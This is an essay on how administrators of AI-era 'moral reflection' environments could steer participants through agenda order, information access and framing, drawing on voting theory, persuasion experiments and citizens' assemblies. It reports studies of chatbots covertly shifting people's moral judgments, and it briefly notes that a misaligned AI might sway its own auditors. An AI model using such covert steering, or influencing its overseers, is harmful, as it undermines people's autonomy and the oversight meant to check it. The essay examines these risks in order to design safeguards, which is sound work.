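# Administrator Capture of Protected Environments for Moral Reflection

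## What a protected reflection environment is and what its administrator decides

A protected reflection environment is a setting that shields people from manipulation while they work out what they value. It consists of the people present, the information, tools and advisers they can use, and the time they have. Writers on advanced AI propose such settings because they expect AI systems, and rivals who use them, to become very good at changing people's minds. The administrator, who sets up and runs the environment, might be a government, a company, a committee, an AI system or the participants themselves. Administrator capture occurs when the administrator uses its position to push the participants toward conclusions that suit the administrator or an outsider who controls it.

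No one has yet built a protected environment for moral reflection, so the evidence on what an administrator could do with one comes by analogy from committees, citizens' assemblies, regulatory agencies, formal theory and experiments with chatbots.

### Why insulate moral reflection at all

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. He counts thinking about what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements as deliberation, and making money, political manoeuvring, persuasive advertising and war as competition. Competition distorts deliberation because it pressures people to adopt whichever ideologies spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available first. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complex, and fears that humanity will end up with values it would not have chosen.

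One remedy is to pause. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop fighting until they have worked out what they want. But they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, and Christiano thinks they can't be counted on to do that. Decoupling lets the competition continue while they deliberate. Alice and Bob each delegate to an AI system that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Once they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the resources. If the AIs follow their owners' intentions and protect them well enough, the owners' conclusions depend little on who is winning the competition. Pausing is a special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

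Christiano admits that persuasion does not fit the scheme. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other does not, but talking also gives each a motive to mislead the other. They could deliberate apart for a time, agree not to manipulate each other, or accept temporary restrictions that lift once people show enough competence. Christiano does not say who would decide what counts as manipulation under such an agreement, or who would judge whether people are competent enough to lift the restrictions.

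The worry about persuasion has strong experimental support. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. AI moved it 4.6 points further. In a second experiment, the debaters were coached on the AI that had beaten them and still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human writing speed. Rules on length and pace could therefore remove AI's advantage over people, although an AI under those rules still persuades as well as a coached elite debater.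 The AIs were also instructed to persuade by providing information, so some of the change in opinion may have come from good deliberation. An environment that kept out everything persuasive would also keep out good arguments.

Christiano also concedes another cost of insulation. Competition weeds out some communities that reason badly, while a perfectly insulated group could hold absurd views indefinitely and keep its resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, examined the opposite danger, that good values are inherently at a disadvantage in competition. Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop that human values arose from Malthusian competition, the struggle of living things for scarce resources. Even if that is right, more competition might not preserve those values, since new conditions may select for different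 ones.

The best-known similar proposal for a whole civilization is the long reflection, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then take a long time to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years, along with the objection that securing humanity in this way would itself require irreversible decisions. In an early interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill said that the structure of the long reflection needed much more work. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats it as one possible form of a broader goal, a society on track for a near-best future.

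### The environment, the strategy and the choices in between

Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, tries to make sense of the values a person would hold if "perfectly wise and informed" by imagining a procedure the person could go through. Gloor calls the options this procedure offers the reflection environment, and the way the person uses them the reflection strategy. People with a conservative strategy guard the convictions they arrived with, while those with an open-minded strategy learn as much as possible before forming any.

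Gloor's example, "my favorite thinking environment", is a comfortable place, perhaps a mansion on a lake, with a well-intentioned superintelligent AI adviser that knows the various schools of philosophy and tries not to favour any values. The participant can run virtual-reality experiments on copies of their own mind, for instance to learn what they would value if they had read the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before. They can also simulate conversations with historical figures, or a life that began in a different family. At the end, they give the AI a precise specification of their values.

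Roughly, the administrator designs the environment and the participant chooses a strategy within it. But some of the participant's choices depend on the administrator. For example, participants can decide when to stop only if the administrator has left that choice open. Someone must settle seven matters in any environment, and even Gloor's example, which is about as permissive as a design can be, settles several of them in advance.

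| Choice | What someone has to decide | In Gloor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Who takes part, and in whose company | One person, who may add others |
| Information | Which facts, arguments and experiences are within reach | Very wide, including simulated lives |
| Advisers | Who gives advice, and by what methods | One AI, as value-neutral as possible |
| Order of topics | What people consider first | The participant decides |
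| Wording | How questions and evidence read | Largely up to the AI adviser |
| Duration | When reflection stops | The participant decides |
| Result | What counts as a conclusion | A precise specification of values, in a format the participant picks |

None of these has a neutral setting. Gloor points out that years alone could make a person lonely and bored, which may distort their conclusions, while companions will pull the person toward the companions' own values. The order in which people encounter considerations can change their conclusions. An adviser needs some method to do philosophy, so even a scrupulous AI brings commitments. Gloor also suspects that insulation would make people less likely to build their identity around urgent causes, because nobody needs rescuing while the outside world is paused. Gloor discusses the writer Wei Dai's observation that much human discussion is tied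 to competition for status and allies. Without that motive, reflection might become purer, or it might lead to conclusions people couldn't bring themselves to act on.

In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggested committing in advance only to what looks good on almost any moral view, such as more time, better empirical understanding and a greater ability to empathize. That is sensible advice about how much time and information to provide, but it doesn't help an administrator decide whether a group should discuss animal suffering before or after population ethics. So designing an environment already takes some moral judgment.

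The administrator's choices fall into three groups, called agenda, access and framing. The agenda covers which questions and options people consider, in what order, and when the process stops. Access covers who may take part or leave, and which information, experts and messages get in. Framing covers how questions, evidence and the group's own views are worded, summarized and presented.

### Steering power

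Let x stand for the participants' starting views and a for the administrator's choices on all seven matters. The outcome, which might be a vote, a report or a set of values, is O(x, a). Steering power is how much O varies with a while x is fixed. Where outcomes have a measurable distance d between them, one simple version is

S(x) = max d(O(x, a), O(x, a′)),

with the maximum over every pair of choices a and a′ that the rules permit. In words, it is the largest difference the administrator could make to the conclusions of the same people.

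This is a working definition, so anyone who applies it has to say how they measure the distance and which choices count as permitted. Tighter rules will usually lower the number. The same group in the same environment might, by chance, reach different conclusions on different days, so the comparison has to be between typical outcomes. Steering power also depends on x, because an administrator has less influence over people who arrive with firm convictions.

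Some chatbot experiments come close to measuring it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss the same 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules (deontology) or from overall consequences (utilitarianism). The groups' starting views were alike on average, and the adviser was the only part of a that differed. Afterwards the groups stood 0.90 standard deviations apart in their inclination toward rules and 0.98 apart in their inclination toward consequences. Two weeks later, with no further contact, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. People answered the same dilemmas each time, so some of the persistence may come from remembering their earlier answers. The two chatbots also span a very wide range of a, and an administrator whose rules required balanced advisers would have a narrower range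 to choose from.

Whoever writes a chatbot's prompt seems to decide which way it pushes people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. Ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and ratings it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.0. Both shifts persisted two weeks later. The chatbot pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale unless they started exactly there. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice, but the researchers report checks that exclude this explanation, and ratings barely moved after neutral conversations. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. The researchers take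 this to mean that nobody noticed the attempt to persuade them, though the evidence is indirect.

Low steering power is not always better. Information is part of a, so if O never varied with a, better evidence would not change anyone's conclusions. The variation participants have reason to fear comes from things they would regard as irrelevant, such as which of two equally good speakers went first.

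An administrator may steer an outcome without meaning to, for example by listing topics in alphabetical order. Administrators may also be unable to predict their effect reliably, as a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests. In it, 274 Americans worked through the dilemmas, some with one of the two chatbots and some alone, and then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination toward rules, which in turn lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies, from abortion freedom to the death penalty. The utilitarian chatbot also shifted people's inclinations, but that shift had no significant effect on their support for any policy. The link from inclinations to policies rests on a statistical mediation analysis, which is weaker evidence than the random assignment used to test the chatbots' effect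 on inclinations. Taken at face value, the results imply that an administrator who chose the rule-based adviser for its clarity would have accidentally reduced support for the policies, and one who chose the utilitarian adviser to win support for a particular policy would probably have failed.

### Two kinds of capture

Administrator capture is the use of steering power to serve the ends of the administrator, or of an outsider who controls the administrator. Accidental steering does not count as capture, though it can do as much damage. In the simpler kind of capture, the administrator serves itself. For example, a company favours conclusions that are good for its products, or a government favours conclusions that help it keep power. In the other kind, an outsider gains control of an administrator who may have started out honest.

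Political scientists and lawyers have studied the outsider's route for decades under the name of regulatory capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a demanding definition by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Under it, regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, and the industry's own intent and action must cause the shift. Inefficiency alone does not qualify, as ProMarket notes, because an agency can depart from its mandate for reasons unrelated to industry pressure.

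Capture is difficult to establish because the charge needs a counterfactual. Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, observes that one has to know what public-interested regulation would have looked like, and almost any policy can pass as serving the public. Moral reflection makes this harder. The natural comparison is with what the participants would have concluded if the administrator had left them alone, but no setting of the environment does that. Gloor adds that a person's values may be "under-defined", meaning that slightly different procedures would lead the same person to confidently adopt very different values. The administrator's steering power over such a person is large, and there is no single correct conclusion from which a captured administrator could have diverted them. Evidence of capture would then have to come from whether the administrator's choices follow its interests, or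 its patron's, more closely than the choices of an administrator with no stake would.

Capture need not involve money. Engstrom distinguishes the classic materialist kind, in which well-organized interests beat diffuse ones, from a cultural kind, in which regulators come to think like the industry they oversee. Engstrom finds little solid evidence for the first and worries that the second is hard to tell apart from ideas winning on their merits. That worry applies especially to an administrator of moral reflection, who is presumably also allowed to change their mind about ethics. Persuasive AI could also achieve the most with the least effort through cultural capture, by influencing the few people who run the environment instead of the many inside it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar risk, that a misaligned AI might sway the people who audit it.

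How much capture would matter depends on its degree. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is neither absolute nor one-dimensional. Engstrom explains a distinction between strong capture, which does so much harm that no regulation would be better, and weak capture, which leaves regulation worse than it should be but still worth having. By the same test, a weakly captured environment might still protect people better than leaving them exposed to the persuaders competing outside it, but a strongly captured one would be worse than no protection at all, particularly if participants trusted it.

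Engstrom also expects capture to go unnoticed in small decisions. Formal rulemaking in the United States includes notice and public participation, so interest groups can raise the alarm, but individual enforcement choices draw far less scrutiny. If the same is true of a reflection environment, its published rules on who may take part are least exposed to capture, and routine matters like the order of a day's topics are most exposed.

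## How control of the agenda steers the outcome

In a group that votes by majority, whoever controls the agenda can decide the result, even if everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind. The order of the agenda can also change people's minds, which matters more for moral reflection, but voting theory is more exact, so it is a better place to start.

### Majority cycles

A majority can prefer x to y, y to z, and yet z to x. Voting theorists call this a cycle, and an agenda setter can exploit it. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with three voters, here called Ana, Ben and Chloe, who must pick one of four options. The setter makes all the proposals but has no vote.

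| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
| Chloe | y | z | w | x |
| Setter | w | x | y | z |

The group starts at z, the setter's least favourite option. The setter first proposes y, which passes because Ben and Chloe prefer it to z. The setter then proposes x, which Ana and Ben prefer to y, and finally w, which Ana and Chloe prefer to x. The group has now reached w, the setter's favourite, through three honest majority votes, even though Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer z to w. They would vote unanimously to return to z, but the setter has no reason to hold that vote.

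The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that such cycles are normal. In his model, each possible policy is a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a point that beats all others, and without one, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to any continuous preferences, provided that no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can end at a point that everybody likes less than some alternative, as it does in the example. The administrator's power to steer such a group is then limited by little more than the range of options.

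The setter can use this power in full only under several conditions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The setter must know everyone's preferences. Voters must support a new proposal even if they barely prefer it to the current one, and must vote sincerely, without planning ahead. The starting position must enter the voting first, so that it can be eliminated early, and there can be no limit on how many proposals the setter makes or how much they differ.

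### Why foresight is not enough

Ana, Ben and Chloe looked only one vote ahead. Voters who look further ahead can partly protect themselves if the setter has to announce the whole sequence of proposals before voting starts. They can then hold the setter to x. But Ali and colleagues proved that this protection disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

Working backwards from the last of the three rounds shows why. In the last round, the setter proposes whatever it likes best among the options that can win, so w would replace x, x would replace y, and y would replace z. With two rounds left, y would therefore lead to w, and z would lead to x. Everyone can see that the first vote, between y and z, decides between w and x. Ana and Chloe prefer w, so they vote for y. Ana does this even though y is her worst option and z her best, because she knows z will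 not survive. The same two people carry the remaining votes for the same reason.

All three would do better if they agreed to reject everything and stay at z. But in the last round Ben and Chloe would both gain by breaking the agreement and voting for y, and Ana can foresee that. Ali and colleagues do not settle how well voters could resist by forming a bloc.

Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to it. Given enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite from every starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable. When the number of options is finite, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough, so three rounds are enough in the example. If a majority had preferred x to w, the condition would have failed at x, and the setter could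 not have moved the outcome away from x.

In the spatial model, the condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions. In three dimensions, the small moves that make almost no difference to the setter form a plane around any point the setter would like to leave, and a majority will nearly always like at least one direction within that plane. The setter can take a small step in that direction, tilted slightly toward its own ideal. If the tilt is small enough, both the majority and the setter gain. This works even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs.

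The argument fails in two dimensions whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals. So a setter in a dispute over one or two issues gains by adding another, even one that is already settled the way the setter wants. An administrator of moral reflection might add issues without meaning to gain from it. How much animals matter, how much future people matter and when welfare may override liberty are already three dimensions, and it would be odd to forbid people from discussing them together.

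A choice also becomes manipulable when the group has something to divide, because the setter can take from one person in each round and share what it takes with the rest. Three rounds are then enough to manipulate the choice under any voting rule that requires a two-thirds majority or less. A group reflecting on what to do with shared resources would be open to this kind of manipulation.

### Agenda control in practice

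In 1977 the law professor Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott described trying agenda control on a flying club that was choosing which aircraft to buy. They wrote the agenda, and the club bought the fleet they were aiming for. Afterwards, members ranked the possible fleets in a questionnaire. These rankings were useful because votes under one agenda do not show what another would have produced. Still, one meeting is not enough to separate the effect of the agenda from everything else that happened there.

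Levine and Plott later studied agendas in the laboratory. Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, consider the influence of procedure on committees well established, and tested a less familiar tool, dividing a group into subcommittees. Two groups of ten Caltech students repeatedly chose one of 15 options, and cash payoffs determined how each student ranked them. The experimenters, acting as the administrator, could not bribe anyone or remove an option from the overall set, but they could split the group into two subcommittees of five and give each subcommittee seven options to choose from. All ten students then voted between the two winners.

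Option A would have beaten every other option in a vote of the whole group. In one arrangement, the experimenters wanted B to win instead. They sent A to a subcommittee where a majority preferred G to A, and B to a subcommittee that preferred B to everything else on its list. G eliminated A, B beat G in the final vote, and the group chose B in all six trials. Across five targets of this kind, the group chose the intended option in 27 of 30 trials. A random pick would have matched it about once in 15 trials.

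Members could propose any option on their own subcommittee's list, but this didn't protect them, because the experimenters had already settled the outcome when they drew up the lists. In a second version, only the subcommittee's chair could second a proposal, and the experimenters appointed chairs who liked the target best. This worked in only 10 of 30 trials, close to the 12 that theory predicted, because the rules often left several options that no other option could defeat.

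The abstract's report that participants thought the mechanism was fair is generous. In the questionnaire, 55% called the first version fair and 80% thought its results reflected people's preferences. For the version with a powerful chair, the figures were 15% and 25%. So participants objected to the chair's visible privilege but mostly accepted a hidden arrangement that controlled them much better. An administrator of moral reflection who wanted to avoid suspicion could decide who goes into which breakout group, and what each group discusses, before anyone arrived, and would have little need to chair the discussion.

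Both versions gave the experimenters large advantages. They knew everyone's preferences exactly, while each student knew only their own. The students were not allowed to talk, and might have noticed more if they had been. Plott and Merlob note that the method could fail if the subcommittees found a way to coordinate. About 94% of votes were sincere, so the students behaved much like the short-sighted voters in McKelvey's theory.

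In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy put 120 people into committees of three with a chair who controlled only the order of three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and cost the other two two points each. Selfish members would vote all three down in any order. In practice, members traded favours, which helped those whose proposals came early. With a chair and open ballots, members supported proposals that cost them points 75% of the time when they came first, 51% when they came second and 28% when they came third.

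Chairs put their own proposal first in 61% of cases, and did so more often as the experiment went on. Only members whose proposals came last punished them for it, while those placed second had something to gain from the chair's goodwill and did not. With open ballots, the last-placed members supported a first-placed proposal 60% of the time if it was the chair's and 76% if it was someone else's. With secret ballots, the figures were 19% and 48%. The punishment was too weak to deter chairs, so an administrator could probably survive being caught as long as enough participants benefited from the agenda. But everyone in this experiment knew that someone had to choose an order and that the chair had got the job by chance. People might react more harshly to an administrator who had promised to be neutral.

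### From votes to moral views

These voting results concern people who already know what they want, whereas a reflection environment is meant to let people find out. Such an environment may not need a vote either. In Christiano's scheme, Alice and Bob each reach their own conclusions and tell their own AI systems what to do. If nobody has to combine those conclusions, an administrator has no majority cycle to exploit. The results apply where an environment has to produce something collective, such as a joint statement of values or a rule for when reflection ends.

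A similar cycle might arise inside one person. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe stand for three moral considerations, such as fairness, welfare and loyalty, and that someone always adopts whichever option does better on most of them. An adviser who chose the comparisons could lead this person from z to w, as before. Someone who gave each consideration a fixed weight and added up the results would avoid the cycle. Whether people reflect more like the first person or the second is an empirical question that the voting experiments can't settle.

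Order also matters when early convictions shape how people receive later arguments. Someone who judged each argument on its merits and added up the results would reach the same view in any order. But suppose people give only half weight to arguments against what they already believe. Two equally strong arguments, one worth +2 and the other −2, reach a person who starts at 0. If the favourable argument comes first, the person moves to +2 and then drops by only 1, ending at +1. If the unfavourable argument comes first, the same person ends at −1. The administrator can therefore reverse the verdict by changing the order, without withholding or misrepresenting anything.

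Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up published in 2015, making people wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of a case did not reduce the effects. Both studies used short questionnaires, so they don't show whether order would still matter after months of reflection. Its effect could fade as people return to the same arguments, or grow as they build further conclusions on the first ones.

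Participants' risk depends partly on which of Gloor's reflection strategies they use. Open-minded participants, who put off forming convictions, give the administrator fewer early commitments to exploit. Participants with a conservative strategy are safer if their convictions predate the environment, but a conviction they form in the first week and then guard could be the result of the administrator's influence. Lyu and colleagues could still detect changes in moral judgment two weeks after a conversation with a chatbot, which is long enough to influence what follows in a typical programme.

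If a group's view drifts back and forth during a long discussion, an administrator who can also end the discussion at any moment can wait until that view favours the outcome they want. Stopping too early also causes ordinary mistakes. In 11 of the 180 committee decisions that Plott and Merlob recorded, the group chose an option that their theory had ruled out. In eight of those cases, a member voted to end while a better option was still untested.

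### What weakens an agenda setter

Small changes in the rules make a large difference to Ana, Ben and Chloe. The table assumes far-sighted voters who start at z. In the last three rows, the setter can make at least three proposals and the process has a known end.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The setter makes one proposal | y |
| The setter makes two proposals | x |
| The setter makes three or more, with a known end | w |
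| The setter announces the whole sequence in advance | x |
| There is no fixed end | y |
| The last vote is between the surviving option and z | y |
| One participant has a veto | That participant's favourite |
| Every participant has a veto | z |

**Deadlines.** A deadline helps the setter because it makes the last offer credible. In the final round, voters can accept x knowing that the setter has no time left to replace it with w. Without a deadline, they know that x would lead to w, so once the group reaches y, Ben and Chloe refuse to move. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter does best with several rounds and a fixed end, and may gain by inventing a deadline. The deadline can be unknown at first, as long as it becomes known a few rounds ahead. A long reflection with no end date would therefore limit this kind of agenda power, and an administrator who suddenly announced that time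 was short would deserve suspicion. However, having no end date also leaves the group at y, the option Ana likes least.

**A final comparison with the starting point.** Parliaments in the Anglo-American tradition normally vote on the status quo last, as Feld and colleagues point out. The setter then cannot obtain any outcome that would lose to the status quo, which rules out w in the example. The rule is easy to apply and check, but it stops working if the setter can keep bringing new bills, because each bill that passes becomes the new status quo. In moral reflection, the comparison is also less independent than it looks, because the people making it have been through the programme. They may now reject their original views for good reasons, or because of the order in which the administrator presented the arguments.

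**Vetoes.** If all three participants have a veto, Ana keeps the group at z. That protects everyone from w, but it also gives great power to whoever chooses the starting point. If only one participant has a veto, that participant replaces the setter as dictator. As the veto holder, Ana would get z, Ben would get x and Chloe would get y. Ali and colleagues' result for groups with something to divide also depends on nobody having a veto, so vetoes might help most where money or other resources are at stake.

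**One-dimensional disputes.** Suppose the only question is how much weight to give animals, on a scale from 0 to 10. The median participant's ideal is 5 and the setter's is 8. If the group starts at 6, the setter can't raise the weight, because a majority will reject anything higher. If the group starts at 3, the setter can get almost 7, which the median participant likes slightly better than 3. If it starts at 0, the setter can get 8. So the setter can still have power when there is only one dimension, but it depends on the starting point being bad for the median participant.

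Discussion may push disputes toward this simpler form. People who talk for long enough may come to agree on what they disagree about, even if they still disagree about the answer. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found some evidence of this in a 2013 study of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue with balanced information. Afterwards, participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single common line, especially on issues that had received less public attention. But whoever organizes the discussion may influence which line people settle on. For example, a group that sees animal ethics as a trade-off between compassion and cost has already set aside the view that animals have rights.

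**Agreement among participants.** Feld and colleagues use a circle called the yolk to measure how far a group is from having an unbeatable option. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideals in half. When it is small, moving the group away from its centre takes a long series of proposals that swing back and forth across the space, and limiting the size of each step makes this harder still. This seems to conflict with Ali and colleagues, who find that near-agreement gives voters no protection. The results differ mostly because Feld and colleagues ask what is feasible with an agenda of reasonable length, while Ali and colleagues allow the setter as many rounds as needed. A cap on the number of votes would make Feld and colleagues' more reassuring result the relevant one, but the cap would be harder to enforce if an AI system could run thousands of quick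 polls in the background.

**The right to amend the agenda.** If Ben could add a proposal after w had passed, he could bring back z and win unanimously. But whoever makes the last proposal would then have the advantage. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work on pork-barrel politics in which the right to propose changes hands and the final proposer is effectively the dictator. Choosing the final proposer by lot would at least keep that power away from the administrator. In Plott and Merlob's first experiment, members could propose anything on their own list and still lost control, which suggests that participants would also need to be able to bring in options from other groups' lists and question how the administrator divided the work.

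In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, open voting made control of the agenda more profitable for the chair, because the chair could see who deserved a favour in return. Secret ballots made it easier to withhold support from a chair who had put their own proposal first. So an environment could publish everything the administrator does and still keep individual votes private.

These rules do little to stop the order of topics from affecting what people believe. The administrator could draw the order by lot, which would prevent deliberate steering but not accidental steering. It could also take several similar groups through the same material in different orders and compare their conclusions, which would give a direct estimate of one part of its steering power. If the groups agreed, participants could worry less about who had arranged the programme. If the groups disagreed, participants would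 know that order mattered but still could not tell which order, if any, had led to the right answer.

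## How control of access steers the outcome

An administrator who leaves the agenda alone can still steer a group by choosing its members and deciding what they learn. Control over information is better understood, because economists have worked out how much it can sway even people who reason perfectly.

### Steering people with true information

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

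Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. Out of 1,000 defendants, the best investigation for the prosecutor flags all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

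An administrator could also steer the outcome through research. Suppose a group will recommend a ban on fish farming if it becomes at least 50% confident that fish suffer. An administrator who wants the ban could commission studies that are sure to detect suffering if fish do suffer and fairly likely to report it even if they don't.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted, because the judge's confidence in guilt must still average 30% and each conviction requires 50% (30/50 = 60%). In the example, the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 600 cases and 0% sure in 400. A judge who required 90% confidence would convict at most 30/90, or a third. A possible defence is to have participants report their confidence instead of voting yes or no, because no choice of investigation would change their expected average confidence. But this only works for people who update their beliefs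 exactly as probability theory requires, and someone who gives half weight to unwelcome arguments does not.

Participants are better protected if they can commission their own inquiries. When the judge convicts, the evidence is exactly balanced, so even slight evidence of innocence would lead to an acquittal. Suppose the judge can order a separate test that is right 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The results for 1,000 defendants are:

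| What the judge has | Convictions | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300 |
| The whole truth | 300 | 0 |
| The prosecutor's best investigation | 600 | 300 |
| That investigation and a test the prosecutor did not expect | 300 | 120 |
| The test alone | 380 | 200 |
| The test and an investigation designed around it | 433 | 200 |

The investigation that wins the prosecutor the most convictions leaves the judge wrong as often as no investigation would. A surprise test halves the number of convictions. A prosecutor who knows about the test in advance can recover some of the lost convictions by splitting defendants into a small group so likely to be guilty that the judge convicts them whatever the test shows, and a large group whose verdicts depend on the test. The judge is then no more accurate than with the test alone. But the test still narrows the range of conviction rates that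 an administrator free to choose any investigation could steer toward, from 0–60% to about 11–43%.

Rival sources help for a similar reason. A defence lawyer who could investigate the 600 flagged defendants would have a strong motive to do so, since any new doubt would free them. But an administrator that chooses the rivals could pick ones who want the same outcome it does.

The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's starting beliefs precisely. If 25% of defendants were guilty instead of 30%, the same investigation would flag 250 guilty people and about 321 innocent ones. A flagged defendant would be only 44% likely to be guilty, so the judge would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The guilt rate could then be as low as 20%, if each convicted defendant was 50% likely to be guilty and everyone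 acquitted was certainly innocent. It could be as high as 70%, if everyone convicted was certainly guilty and each acquitted defendant was 50% likely to be guilty. An administrator that surveys participants' moral views on arrival, perhaps for good reasons, removes much of this uncertainty.

### The jury as a working example

Trial juries deliberate in something like a protected environment. Jurors may not discuss the case with outsiders or research it themselves, and a judge decides what evidence they hear. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, let a judge exclude even relevant evidence if it is much more likely to mislead or prejudice the jury than to inform it. Judges often keep out hearsay, a defendant's past crimes and testimony about character.

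In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended this practice of controlling what evidence people get, without asking them, to make their beliefs more accurate. He called it epistemic paternalism. He rejected the natural principle that anyone who controls the evidence on a question should hand over everything relevant that is easy to provide, because people sometimes make more mistakes with the extra evidence than without it. For example, jurors who hear about an old burglary conviction may give it far more weight than it deserves, so a judge who knows this can make the verdict more accurate by keeping it from them.

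Critics object that this treats adults as unable to handle evidence, and does so without their consent. Participants in a reflection environment could consent to exclusion rules before entering, although they could not know exactly what they were agreeing to miss. Critics also disagree about what it means for someone to be better off as a thinker. A person might reach the right answer without understanding why the opposing case fails, and in moral reflection that understanding may be much of the point. John Stuart Mill had earlier defended open debate on the grounds that whoever suppresses an opinion may be wrong about it. People who discover that someone has withheld evidence from them may also stop trusting the rest of what they hear.

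I think the most serious difficulty for moral reflection is that Goldman's defence depends on accuracy.

DNA evidence occasionally shows whether a verdict was right, so courts have some way to learn which rules for excluding evidence help. Ethics has no equivalent test, so an administrator that hid an argument because it misleads people would have to rely on its own view of what they ought to conclude.

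Peters points out in *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment* that US law gives its strongest protection to speech meant to influence political decisions but routinely restricts speech meant to influence courts, even though court decisions can matter just as much. An administrator who cites the jury as a precedent therefore has to explain why moral reflection is more like a trial than an election.

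Trials also restrain the judge in ways that a reflection environment might not restrain its administrator. Other people write the rules of evidence. Two opposing sides decide what to present and argue over exclusions on the record, and a higher court can review the judge's rulings. Jurors can read everything they missed after the trial, whereas participants in a long reflection might wait decades. An administrator could copy some of this by letting rival advocates contest each exclusion and giving outsiders a full list of what was kept out. That would be much harder if an AI system filtered thousands of messages a day.

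### Who chooses the experts

Organizers of citizens' assemblies have more influence through the speakers they invite than through outright bans on information, which are rare. Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020), in *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings*, studied the Irish Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 citizens spent two weekends on climate policy in 2017. The members heard from 15 experts and six people with personal experience of climate action. The chair also condensed about 1,200 submissions from the public and organizations into a "signpost document" for members. A steering group of the chair and elected members shaped the choice of speakers, with advice from an expert body. They looked for good communicators and a balance of perspectives.

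The researchers scored videos of the talks for clear and engaging delivery, then checked how many of each speaker's proposals reached the final ballot. Good delivery helped but was not enough by itself. Experts did well if they communicated effectively and made many proposals, while the other speakers did well with a few distinctive ones. Proposals that several speakers made also tended to succeed. Five of one speaker's nine proposals reached the ballot, and other speakers had also made four of those five.

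With only 21 speakers, the study can't establish what caused a proposal to succeed. Speakers may have repeated certain ideas because those ideas were already prominent in Irish politics. But only one speaker raised food waste, and the assembly took up two of that speaker's four proposals, so it might never have considered the subject if the organizers had invited someone else. Inviting several speakers who agree could also make a proposal look better supported than it is, even if each is honest and well qualified.

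The evidence is mixed on whether the information or the discussion changes people's minds. Muradova and colleagues cite an Australian citizens' jury in which opinions moved mostly while participants were receiving information, before they deliberated. Research on an Irish assembly found the opposite. If the Australian pattern is typical, an administrator who controls the speakers does most of the steering before the discussion starts.

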